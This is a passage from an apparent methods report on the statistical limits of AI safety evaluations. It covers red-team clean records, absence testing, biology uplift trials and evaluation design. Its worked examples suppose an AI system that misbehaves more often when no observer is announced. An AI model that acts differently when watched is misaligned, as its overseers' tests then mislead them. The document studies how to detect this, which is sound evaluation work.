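*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* measures the same evidence by how much a clean record should shift the odds between two rates. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, a clean record favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, because a clean record is likely at either rate. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean record favours half a given rate over the full rate by less than a factor of two when the full rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For dangers that rare, the paper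 recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

The paper also argues that benchmarks get too little credit, since at a 1% rate a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response. This comparison is less favourable than it sounds, because a 1% rate predicts about five harmful responses in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. The paper's formulas imply that a single harmful response can be evidence for the higher rate and still carry less weight than a clean record only if the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. If the claim is that the system cannot produce the harmful response at all, one confirmed case refutes it.

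### Prompts and tools nobody tried

The upper limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose 5% of real users know a technique that the evaluator doesn't, and it succeeds half the time. All 300 test attempts may fail, which gives a limit of 1.0%, but the success rate among real users is at least 2.5%. Further attempts without the technique would lower the limit without revealing the mistake. As with failure rates within tasks, the success rate among real users is not identifiable from this kind of data.

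*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as a lower bound on capability. A success proves that the system can do at least that much, but real users may get considerably more out of it, and nobody knows how much more. *Safety Cases* (2024) concludes that a developer who argues that a system is safe because it can't cause a catastrophe must show a large margin of safety, since tools and software later built around the system can add capabilities. According to the paper, GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is hard to rule out that such additions could make AI systems dangerous.

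Skilled attempts to break a system provide more evidence than additional weak ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a team of testers that would break a dangerous system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds shift ninefold towards the acceptable system. The same shift would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a harmful response if the dangerous system responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one to 0.05%. If the team would instead break the acceptable system 85% of the time, one failure shifts the odds only 1.5-fold. These rates are invented, and a real evaluator seldom knows how often a team would break a dangerous system, since that requires testing the team on systems known to be dangerous.

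Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens as AI systems improve while tests have gaps. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the most severe danger that the tests detect as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. If the true level is $y_t$ and the tests detect dangers around level $u$ at a rate $r(u)$, the probability that the estimate $\hat y$ is no higher than some level $y$ is

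$$P(\hat y \le y)=\exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The estimate can never exceed the true level, so it is too low on average. Suppose the tests detect dangers at a constant rate of one per unit of severity. When a system is one unit past a danger threshold, there is still a 37% chance that the tests have found nothing above the threshold. That chance falls to 5% when the system is three units past it. If nobody has built tests for the levels just above the threshold, $r$ is zero there, and the chance of detection doesn't rise until the system is past the gap.

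Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that a sudden advance doesn't go unnoticed for long. Their model is theoretical, and they acknowledge that the detection rates are hard to measure. It also assumes that dangers can be ranked on one scale, which is doubtful for skills as different as hacking and biology. But it shows why negative reports on successive systems can be misleading, since the true level of danger may be rising while the estimate stays the same.

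### Making absence the claim to prove

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the usual test. The evaluator sets a threshold $p_0$ and assumes that the system's success rate is at least $p_0$ until the data show otherwise. After $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, the evaluator may conclude that the rate is below $p_0$ only if a system with a rate of exactly $p_0$ would have at most a 5% chance of $k$ or fewer successes. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it works in small samples.

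With this test, low power makes it harder to declare a system safe. If the threshold is 5%, the smallest possible test has 59 attempts and allows no successes. A system with a true rate of 1% is well below the threshold but passes this test only 55% of the time. The evaluator can raise the power by making more attempts and allowing a few successes:

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance that a system with a 1% rate passes |
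|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

#### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A sequential test can need fewer attempts because the evaluator checks the results as they arrive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which tracks how much more probable the results are at an acceptable rate than at the threshold. If the acceptable rate is 1% and the threshold is 5%, each failed attempt multiplies this ratio by $0.99/0.95$, or 1.04, and each success divides it by 5. The evaluator might declare the rate to be below the threshold when the ratio reaches 20 and give up when it falls to about 0.2.

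Under this rule, a system that never succeeds passes after 73 attempts, and each success adds 39 to the number of failures required. A system with a 5% success rate passes about 4% of the time. A system with a 1% rate passes 88% of the time. Its test takes about 98 attempts on average, whether or not it passes, which is a fifth fewer than the fixed test of 124. If the system never succeeds, the saving is 41%, in line with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's figure of up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The saving comes from not having to plan for successes that may never occur, since an evaluator who was certain of seeing none could have used the fixed test of 59.

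Some tests stay valid however often the analyst looks at the data, so the analyst can stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistical practice, simulates such tests. At any given sample size, they detect a real effect less often than a fixed test planned for that size.

#### Several capabilities at once

An evaluator who tests ten capabilities has ten chances to declare a dangerous one absent by mistake. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For a threshold of a 5% success rate, this raises the minimum number of attempts per capability from 59 to 104. Simes's correction is more lenient. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with a tenth of the 5% significance level, the next with two tenths, and so on. Passing Simes's test shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, so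 the evaluator needs a further step to identify which.

No correction is necessary if the evaluator claims only that all ten capabilities are below their thresholds and requires all ten tests to pass. If any capability is at or above its threshold, that capability's test alone limits the chance of a false claim to 5%.

#### Audits of published results

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports that a capability is absent were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. In the worst case, the power is zero. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 1%, even zero successes gives an upper limit of 3.0% on the success rate, so no result could support the claim that the rate is below the threshold.

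Low power was common in AI research before evaluations of dangerous capabilities began. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) reviewed experiments in natural language processing. For several tasks in GLUE, a popular set of benchmarks, the test sets were so small that most attempted comparisons with the best existing systems lacked adequate power. Typical studies with human raters also had too little power to detect small differences. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 point on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

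The researchers in that audit were mostly trying to show that a new system was better, so they had reason to want more power. A developer who hopes to find no dangerous capability has the opposite incentive under the conventional test, because a smaller evaluation is more likely to give that result. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's version removes this incentive because a smaller sample supports only a weaker claim.

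### Trials of AI help with biology

Some of the most important claims of "no effect" come from randomised trials of uplift, the increase in what people can do with an AI system's help. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, with the experts using a version without refusals. Everyone completed five written tasks, which graders scored from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

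With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. None of these differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. But according to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that measure and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

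The correction greatly reduced power. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If the correction covered all of them, each needed a p-value below 0.001 to be significant. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, power for the same difference falls to about 25%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* found a similar loss in a simulation with 20 outcomes, three of them with real effects. With the Bonferroni correction, the chance of any false positive stayed near 5%, but the tests detected only about 1.3 of the three real effects on average.

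The same correction guards against false reassurance in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test, but in OpenAI's trial it guarded against false alarms, even though OpenAI says that a missed risk may be much worse than a false alarm. OpenAI acknowledges that the trial could detect only very large effects. Money and time limited the number of participants, and so did safety, because each additional participant learns something about creating biological threats.

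OpenAI interprets the results sensibly in places, saying that access to GPT-4 may help experts find information. But in its summary, OpenAI says that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". A non-significant result does not establish that upper limit.

#### The 2026 laboratory trial

Written answers don't show whether people can do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five practical tasks. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them access to leading AI systems and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

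Four people with AI help completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI help cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group give 90% power to detect that difference. Using the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. These figures are informative because, unlike "observed power", they take only the baseline rate from the data.

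Other outcomes suggested a benefit from AI help. People with AI help had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and on one the difference was nearly significant (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, this difference was significant (p = 0.025), but not after correcting for the five tasks. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, but these steps are not independent, since nobody can reach a later step without completing the earlier ones.

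After seeing the results, the researchers combined the five tasks in a Bayesian model with partial pooling. They estimated that AI help multiplied completion of the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical new task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The core-sequence estimate rose from below 1 to above 1 because the sequence had only nine successes and the pooled estimate also drew on the other results.

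How much the pooled model should borrow across tasks is debatable. Its ELPD-LOO score was only 1.8 higher than that of the same model with separate effects for each task, which is below the software's threshold for a reliable difference. The other models the researchers tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks differed. The paper concludes that average uplift is probably modest and that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. This is reasonable for a typical task, but it depends on the tasks being similar enough to inform one another.

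#### A clear effect on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI help had a large effect when novices answered biology questions at a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5-fold. The paper reports that people with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

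A direct comparison suggests that the effects in the two studies differ, although the studies' separate conclusions don't show this. The odds ratio in the laboratory trial was 0.78, and by a rough calculation the logarithms of the two odds ratios differ by about 2.3 standard errors. The effect on completing the laboratory sequence was therefore probably smaller than the effect on computer-based questions. The studies had different participants and tasks, so the comparison can't show why the effects would differ.

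### Equivalence testing

To claim that an effect is negligible, an analyst can use equivalence testing, which means stating the smallest effect that would matter and testing whether the data rule it out. The standard method is two one-sided tests, one against a harmful increase of the stated size and one against an equally large decrease. Both tests pass at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within those bounds. A safety evaluator usually needs only the test against the increase.

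The laboratory trial rules out a tripling of the completion rate with AI help, because its 95% interval ends at 2.62. It doesn't rule out a doubling, for which the one-sided p-value is about 0.07, so it can't support the claim that AI help has no effect.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that support medical and other high-stakes decisions, builds this into its verdicts. A system passes if the interval lies on the safe side of the threshold and fails if it lies on the other side. If the interval includes the threshold, the verdict is "inconclusive", so a system can't pass merely because the sample was small.

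In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend an equivalence test whenever an uplift trial's result is not significant. They also want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and prefer lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, with uncorrected p-values also reported.

The choice of smallest effect matters more than any of these details. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a fivefold increase in performance. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a one-sided test with 95% power needs about 45 people per group to detect a fivefold increase, but about 440 to detect a doubling. The laboratory trial easily rules out a fivefold increase, so it would count as evidence of safety if that were the bound.

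Ratios are also unreliable when success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI but some people do with it, as a sign that the system has given people a new capability. But if the true unaided success rate is 2%, a group of 76 unaided people will have no successes about 22% of the time. A single success in the AI group would then produce an infinite ratio by chance.

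### When proof of absence costs too much

The main objection to these standards is that a safe system might never meet them at a realistic cost. If AI help truly made no difference in the laboratory trial, ruling out a doubling with 80% power would have taken about 360 people per group, nearly five times as many as took part. The trial lasted eight weeks and its results appeared six months after it ended, and by then developers had released newer systems. Vaccaro and colleagues, who favour strict trials, warn that repeating a full study too often could stall evaluation and leave policymakers dealing with outdated threats.

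One proposal is to predict uplift from benchmark scores, which are cheaper, and run human trials only for spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would save time, but the prediction formula needs a coefficient for each benchmark. Analysts would have to estimate these coefficients from the few existing uplift trials, so they would again be fitting several parameters to a few data points.

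For automated tests, the cost depends mostly on how rare a danger the tests must rule out. At AISI's average of about $10 for a long run, 3,000 attempts would cost about $30,000, which a leading developer can easily afford. Lowering the limit from 0.1% to 0.001% would take 300,000 attempts and cost about $3 million. It would also take enough different scenarios to make the attempts roughly independent. Once a system has the capability, no amount of testing can prove it absent. *Safety Cases* therefore considers arguments from inability weak for future systems, since a system that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

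This objection is a good argument against making approval depend entirely on proof of absence, but an inconclusive result is still not a negative one. A developer can respond to uncertainty with safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds no strong evidence in existing evaluations that AI systems can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the evaluations provide limited information. It nevertheless considers Anthropic largely justified in activating stricter precautions for one of its systems. A developer who adds safeguards no longer has to prove that the capability is absent, but does need evidence that the safeguards rarely fail. If $n$ tests of the safeguards produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is again roughly $3/n$.

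## Designing an evaluation that can tell the models apart

Before testing begins, an evaluator can run simulations like those described earlier to find out whether a planned evaluation could tell the candidate models apart. For most of the models discussed so far, these simulations take little computing time compared with weeks of testing.

### Rehearsing the analysis on simulated results

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend this check, called model recovery, to psychologists before they run an experiment. Adapted to a safety evaluation, the procedure is:

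1. Write down the candidate models as formulas, leaving out any that wouldn't change a decision.
2. Choose plausible parameter values for each model, including the smallest effect that would matter.
3. Generate a few thousand artificial datasets from each model, with the planned numbers of AI systems, tasks and runs, and with a realistic correlation between repeated runs.
4. Fit every candidate to every dataset and apply the planned selection rule.
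5. Tabulate how often the rule selects each candidate when each one is true.
6. If the rule often selects the wrong model, change the design or the rule and start again.

Suppose an evaluator plans to fit a trend to 12 AI systems and has three candidates. The percentages in this table are invented:

| True trend | Rule selects straight line | Rule selects line with a break | Rule selects smooth acceleration |
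|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Line with a break | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Smooth acceleration | 60% | 15% | 25% |

The evaluator will know only which trend the rule selected, so the columns matter more than the rows. The rule selects a straight line 90% of the time when that is the true trend. But if the three trends were equally plausible beforehand, only 44% of its straight-line selections would be correct (90 out of 90 + 55 + 60). Wilson and Collins found the same pattern when they simulated five learning models and used BIC to choose among them. BIC always selected the first model when it was true, but only 54% of its selections of that model were correct. It selected the fifth model only 30% of the time when that model was true, but 97% of its selections of that model were correct.

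The table can also show that the evaluator is drawing too fine a distinction. If a break and a smooth acceleration would lead to the same decision, the evaluator can treat them as one answer. When the rule selects either one, the trend bends 89% of the time. But the rule misses more than half of all bends, so it can't reliably show that a trend has no bend.

The recovery rates hold only for the parameter values in the simulation. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated behaviour less noisy, the same models became much easier to distinguish. An evaluator should therefore repeat the simulation with pessimistic values, especially for the scatter between AI systems, which is hard to guess.

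#### Using the simulations after the results are in

*Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2004) introduced a related method for choosing between two models that can imitate each other. As *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) describes it, the analyst first measures how much better model A fits the real data than model B does. The analyst then simulates many datasets from each model, fits both models to every dataset, and records the same difference in fit. The method selects the model whose simulations more often produce a difference like the real one.

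Unlike AIC and BIC, this method accounts for one curve being more flexible than another with the same number of parameters, because the simulations show how well each curve fits data generated by the other. For more than two candidates, Schultheis and Naidu compare the whole set of fits. In the simplest version, they find the ten simulated datasets whose fits most resemble those of the real data and select the model that generated most of them.

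The parameter values for the simulations can come from ranges set in advance or from fits to resamples of the real data. Schultheis and Naidu tried both with three curves that describe how people forget. Setting the ranges in advance worked better, while taking the values from the data was often worse than choosing the best-fitting curve. This is probably because a flexible model fitted to data from a simpler one will reproduce its behavior, so the two sets of simulations look alike.

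The model that fits best in a comparison can still describe the behaviour badly. Wilson and Collins cite an example in which an artificial learner chooses between two options, and which option is better sometimes changes. A model that merely repeats earlier choices fits the learner's behaviour better than a model that responds to rewards. But when the repeating model generates its own choices, it never switches to the newly better option, although switching is the main thing the learner does. Wilson and Collins therefore advise simulating from the best-fitting model and checking that it reproduces the important patterns in the real data.

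### More tasks or more runs

If the simulations show too little power, the evaluator has to decide where to add data. Let $v_b$ be the variance in the success probability between tasks, and $v_w$ the average variance between runs of the same task. With $N$ unrelated tasks and $R$ runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v_b+v_w/R}{N}}$$

Adding tasks shrinks both parts of the error, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second. Suppose $v_b$ is 0.16 and $v_w$ is 0.09, which would fit an AI system that succeeds in about half its runs. For the table's last column, suppose also that two similar systems attempt the same tasks and that the true difference between them has a variance of only 0.01 across tasks.

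| Design | Runs per system | Standard error of one system's score | Standard error of the difference between two similar systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 7.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 50 tasks, ten runs each | 500 | 5.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |

Running each of 50 tasks ten times is a poor use of 500 runs when estimating a single system's score, because even unlimited runs of those tasks would leave an error of 5.7 points. Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repetition of their programming problems would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for a typical system and by at most 23% for any system they compared.

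#### When repeated runs are worth the money

A new task can cost far more than another run. Bowyer and colleagues mention a test set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost about $2 million to produce, or nearly $4,000 per contract. If a task costs $c_t$ and a run costs $c_r$, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget has

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{v_w\,c_t}{v_b\,c_r}}$$

runs per task. With the variances above, tasks at $4,000 and runs at $10, this gives 15 runs per task. If the evaluator will reuse the tasks for 20 AI systems, each system's share of the cost is $200 per task and the best number is three or four. The exact number matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if five runs are best at the assumed prices, and tasks turn out to cost ten times more or less than assumed, five runs widen the interval by only 1% to 9% compared with the ideal.

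Repeating runs also helps when comparing systems. When two systems attempt the same tasks, or one system attempts them under two conditions, differences in difficulty largely cancel and most of the remaining error comes from chance variation between runs. For these comparisons, the table shows that ten runs on 50 tasks work better than one run on 200. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of AI systems and found that run-to-run noise in the difference usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair must be about 8 points to be statistically significant with one run per problem, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging many runs.

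This advantage depends on the difference being similar across tasks. If announcing an observer changes behaviour a lot in a few scenarios and not at all in the rest, then $v_b$ for the difference is large and the evaluator again needs more scenarios.

Some questions can't be answered with one run per task. A single run doesn't show whether the system failed by chance or always fails that task, so it can't separate $v_b$ from $v_w$. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough for a useful estimate of how strongly runs of the same problem agree, and recommend a pilot of that size before choosing the final design. Zhao's method for detecting whether failure rates change during a task also requires pairs of runs. A claim about one task, such as an attack on a specific network, needs repeated runs of that task.

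Adding tasks or runs won't remove an error that comes from a choice the evaluator never varies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging reduces noise from questions, prompt wordings and repeats, but doesn't reduce the effect of the scoring method or the temperature (a setting that controls how random the AI system's output is) unless the evaluator tries several. An evaluator planning ten runs per task could therefore word the prompt differently in each run, and repeat part of the evaluation with a different scoring method.

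### Testing where the predictions differ

Two curves may agree over most of their range, and tasks in that range then do little to distinguish them. Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Better data with fewer participants and trials*, show how much a better choice of test points can save. They simulated an experiment on memory with two candidate curves for the probability of recalling a word after $t$ seconds:

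$$\text{power: } a(t+1)^{-b}\qquad\text{exponential: } ae^{-bt}$$

The simulated data came from the exponential curve. At each stage, a program chose the delay expected to be most informative about which of the two curves was true, simulated 30 attempts at recall, and updated the probability of each curve. After three stages, or 90 attempts, the exponential typically had a probability above 95%. With random delays, it took 180 attempts to reach 90%. The program chose delays of about 16, 96 and 97 seconds, whereas conventional designs for such experiments concentrate on short delays.

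The same reasoning applies to the Weibull and log-logistic curves for METR's data. With the earlier values (a Weibull shape of 0.6 and a log-logistic slope of 0.8), the curves predict:

| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Weibull success rate | Log-logistic success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 29.3% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 8.3% |

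Tasks far beyond a system's horizon are the most useful for telling the two curves apart, and tasks near it hardly help. About 75 unrelated tasks at 20 times the horizon would distinguish a success rate of 1.5% from one of 8.3% with at least 80% power, compared with the 600 to 700 very short tasks needed to distinguish the same curves. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, each task would take a person 240 hours, which is impractical, but for an older system with a ten-minute horizon, each would take a little over three hours. An evaluator interested in the shape of the curve might therefore learn more from a weak AI system than from the newest one.

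As with the very short tasks, however, refitting both curves would reduce the saving, so the actual saving needs to be checked by simulation. Also, success on very long tasks is evidence about success on very short ones only if one formula holds across the whole range, so an evaluator who needs to know the 99% horizon still has to test short tasks.

When there are many design choices, a computer can search through them. Melinscak and Bach (2020), in *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, used this approach to design experiments on how animals and people learn to associate a signal with an outcome. Their first test estimated how fast a simulated learner learned. The optimised design gave a more accurate estimate than a standard one in about 59% of head-to-head comparisons when the program was given only vague information about the learning speed, and in 63% to 69%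 when it was given the exact value. These gains are modest, but the standard design was already fairly accurate.

An optimised design depends heavily on the list of candidates and may be useless if the true curve is not among them, so it is sensible to keep some tasks spread over the whole range. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* treats simulating the final design to confirm that it recovers the models as a critical step, since an experiment that fails this check would probably waste its budget. An evaluator who chooses new tasks based on earlier results has to allow for this in the analysis, as with other sequential tests.

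### Recording more than pass or fail

Scoring runs in finer detail can add power without adding runs. Suppose each run has an underlying quality that follows a normal distribution, and a run passes if its quality exceeds a threshold. If half the runs pass, an evaluator who records only whether each run passed needs about 1.6 times as many runs to detect a small shift in average quality as one who records the quality itself. The factor rises to 2.9 if 10% pass and to about 14 if 1% pass. Graded scores are therefore most valuable for the hardest tasks, where an evaluator would otherwise see only failures.

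The grade is usually the number of steps completed, as in the laboratory trial of AI help, or the most serious stage reached, as in AISI's hacking scenarios. Either grade may fail to measure the danger. If a system gets better at the early steps of an attack but still cannot complete a later step that every attack requires, its average grade rises while its chance of completing an attack stays at zero. An evaluator should define the steps in advance and report full completions as well as the grade.

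Grading that requires judgement adds its own error, particularly when an AI system does it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests that combining AI grades with a smaller set of human grades is worthwhile if the squared correlation between the two is at least 0.4, and that the AI grader is too poor to use if that figure is below 0.2.

### Three policies when the data stay few

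Sometimes no affordable design will separate the candidates, for example because only a dozen AI systems exist. Statisticians disagree about what to do then.

#### Keep the simplest adequate model

Supporters of this policy add a term only when the data justify it. They argue that a parameter the data can't determine makes estimates unstable and forecasts erratic, and can prevent software from finding a fit. Kwa and colleagues reasoned this way when they kept a straight line for their first 12 systems, and so did Ord when he proposed a constant failure rate as the default.

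The main objection is that weak data never justify a more complex model, so the policy selects the simple model whether or not it is true. Supporters can reply that "adequate" should mean more than surviving a 5% test. The analyst should also look for patterns that the simple model fails to reproduce, and can use a more lenient threshold for accepting a more complex model, such as the 20% level that Matuschek and colleagues used in their simulations. This reply works well for secondary features of the model, but less well for the effect that the evaluation set out to test, because leaving that effect out assumes the answer to the question being tested.

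#### Fit the fullest model that the design justifies

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) argues that researchers should choose a statistical model based on the experiment's design, not its results. In its example, a company compares two cat foods by serving each one once a day for 28 days, but only seven cats eat the 56 meals. Some cats may prefer one recipe, so a model that leaves out individual preferences will exaggerate how well the result applies to other cats. An evaluator who runs seven scenarios four times under each of two conditions has the same problem, because the 56 results come from only seven scenarios.

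Barr and colleagues report that leaving out such variation can produce very many false positives, while including it when it doesn't exist reduces power only slightly. They also found that using the data to choose what to include typically gave a negligible advantage. Their advice applies to testing hypotheses chosen in advance, and they accept more flexible methods for exploration.

Critics object that small samples cannot support such models, and Matuschek and colleagues did find a noticeable loss of power. One solution is to keep the full model and add priors that make implausibly large effects unlikely. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues likewise prefer the richer of two nested models, with sensible priors. The priors keep the estimates stable, and the report still includes the uncertain effect, with a wide interval. With very few runs, though, the estimate can depend mainly on the prior,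 as the table of estimates after 5 lapses in 10 runs showed.

Adding a feature to a model can also improve its other estimates, even if the feature itself is of no interest. Wilson and Collins simulated learners that tended to favour one side. Including this bias in the model made the estimates of how fast they learned much more accurate, because choices caused by the bias no longer counted as noise.

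#### Report or average several models

The wildlife statisticians Kenneth Burnham and David Anderson popularised a third approach, which avoids choosing. Each model gets a weight that depends on how far its AIC is above the best one's. If the gap for model $i$ is $\Delta_i$, the weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

In the 40-run example, the two-rate model's AIC is 0.59 lower than the single-rate model's, which gives them weights of 57% and 43%. The two-rate model estimates that the misbehaviour rate is 20 percentage points higher when no observer is announced, and the single-rate model assumes no difference. The weighted average is about 11 points, or about 7 if the weights are calculated with BIC instead of AIC.

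One objection to averaging is that the 11-point estimate may not match any real effect. If observation has either no effect or a large one, a team that plans for an 11-point effect is wrong either way. Defenders of averaging reply that the analyst should average the predictions and also show each model's prediction. For the trends that Moss fitted, readers would then see the full range of forecast dates, which is more useful than any single date.

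The weights also depend on the list of candidates. If an analyst compares one straight line with five similar upward curves and all six score equally well, the curves together receive five sixths of the weight only because there are more of them. A Bayesian method called stacking reduces this problem by choosing all the weights at once so that the combined prediction does as well as possible on left-out data. A near-copy of another model adds nothing to that combination. But the analyst then has to estimate the weights from a small sample, so with a dozen AI systems, openly stated equal weights may be no worse.

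These policies can apply to different parts of one analysis. For example, an evaluator testing the effect of an observer could always estimate that effect and let it vary between scenarios, keep the rest of the model simple, and give forecasts under every trend that fits about equally well.

### Letting the costs set the threshold

A 5% threshold is seldom the right one for deciding how to act. Suppose an evaluator must decide whether to treat an AI system as behaving differently when an observer is announced. Treating it that way means another round of covert testing, which we count as a loss of one unit. Failing to do so when the difference is real means relying on misleading tests, which we count as a loss of ten.

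| Decision | Observer makes no difference | Observer changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one rate | 0 | 10 |
| Act on two rates | 1 | 0 |

If $q$ is the probability, given the data, that the difference is real, the expected loss is $10q$ from acting on one rate and $1-q$ from acting on two. The evaluator should therefore act on two rates when $q$ is above 1/11, or about 9%.

This rule translates into a threshold for the likelihood ratio statistic $W$. Suppose the evaluator thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of true rates of 10% and 30%, and a 90% chance of equal rates. Using the large-sample distributions of $W$, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

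| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold for $W$, 20 runs per condition | Threshold for $W$, 100 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the conventional threshold of 3.84 is almost exactly right with 100 runs per condition. With 20 runs per condition, it is far too strict, and the right threshold corresponds to a test at about the 25% level. In the 40-run example, $W$ is 2.59, so the evaluator should act as if both conditions have the same rate if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, but as if the rates differ if it is ten times as bad. If a miss is more than about 33 times as bad, no result from 20 runs per condition could justify acting as if the rates are the same, so the evaluator should either take the precaution whatever the result or run a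 larger test.

The 10% and the weights given to the two errors are guesses, but an evaluator who uses the 5% test with 20 runs and the same prior also makes an assumption, implicitly treating a miss as only about three times as bad as a false alarm. It is better to state such an assumption than to leave it implicit. A lower threshold does not make the evidence stronger, but the evaluator can order more testing because $W$ is 2.59 and still report that the difference is uncertain.

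### A reporting checklist

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics. For a small safety evaluation, readers need at least:

- the numbers of runs, tasks, task families and AI systems, and which of these the conclusion is meant to generalise over
- the candidate models and the selection rule, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results
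- the smallest effect that would change a decision, and how often the design would have detected it
- an estimate and interval for that effect, even if the selection rule dropped it
- Wilson or Bayesian intervals for rates, instead of the usual error bars
- the predictions of every model that fits about as well as the chosen one
- the costs of a miss and a false alarm that the evaluator assumed
- the outcome of each individual run, so that others can fit models that the evaluator didn't consider
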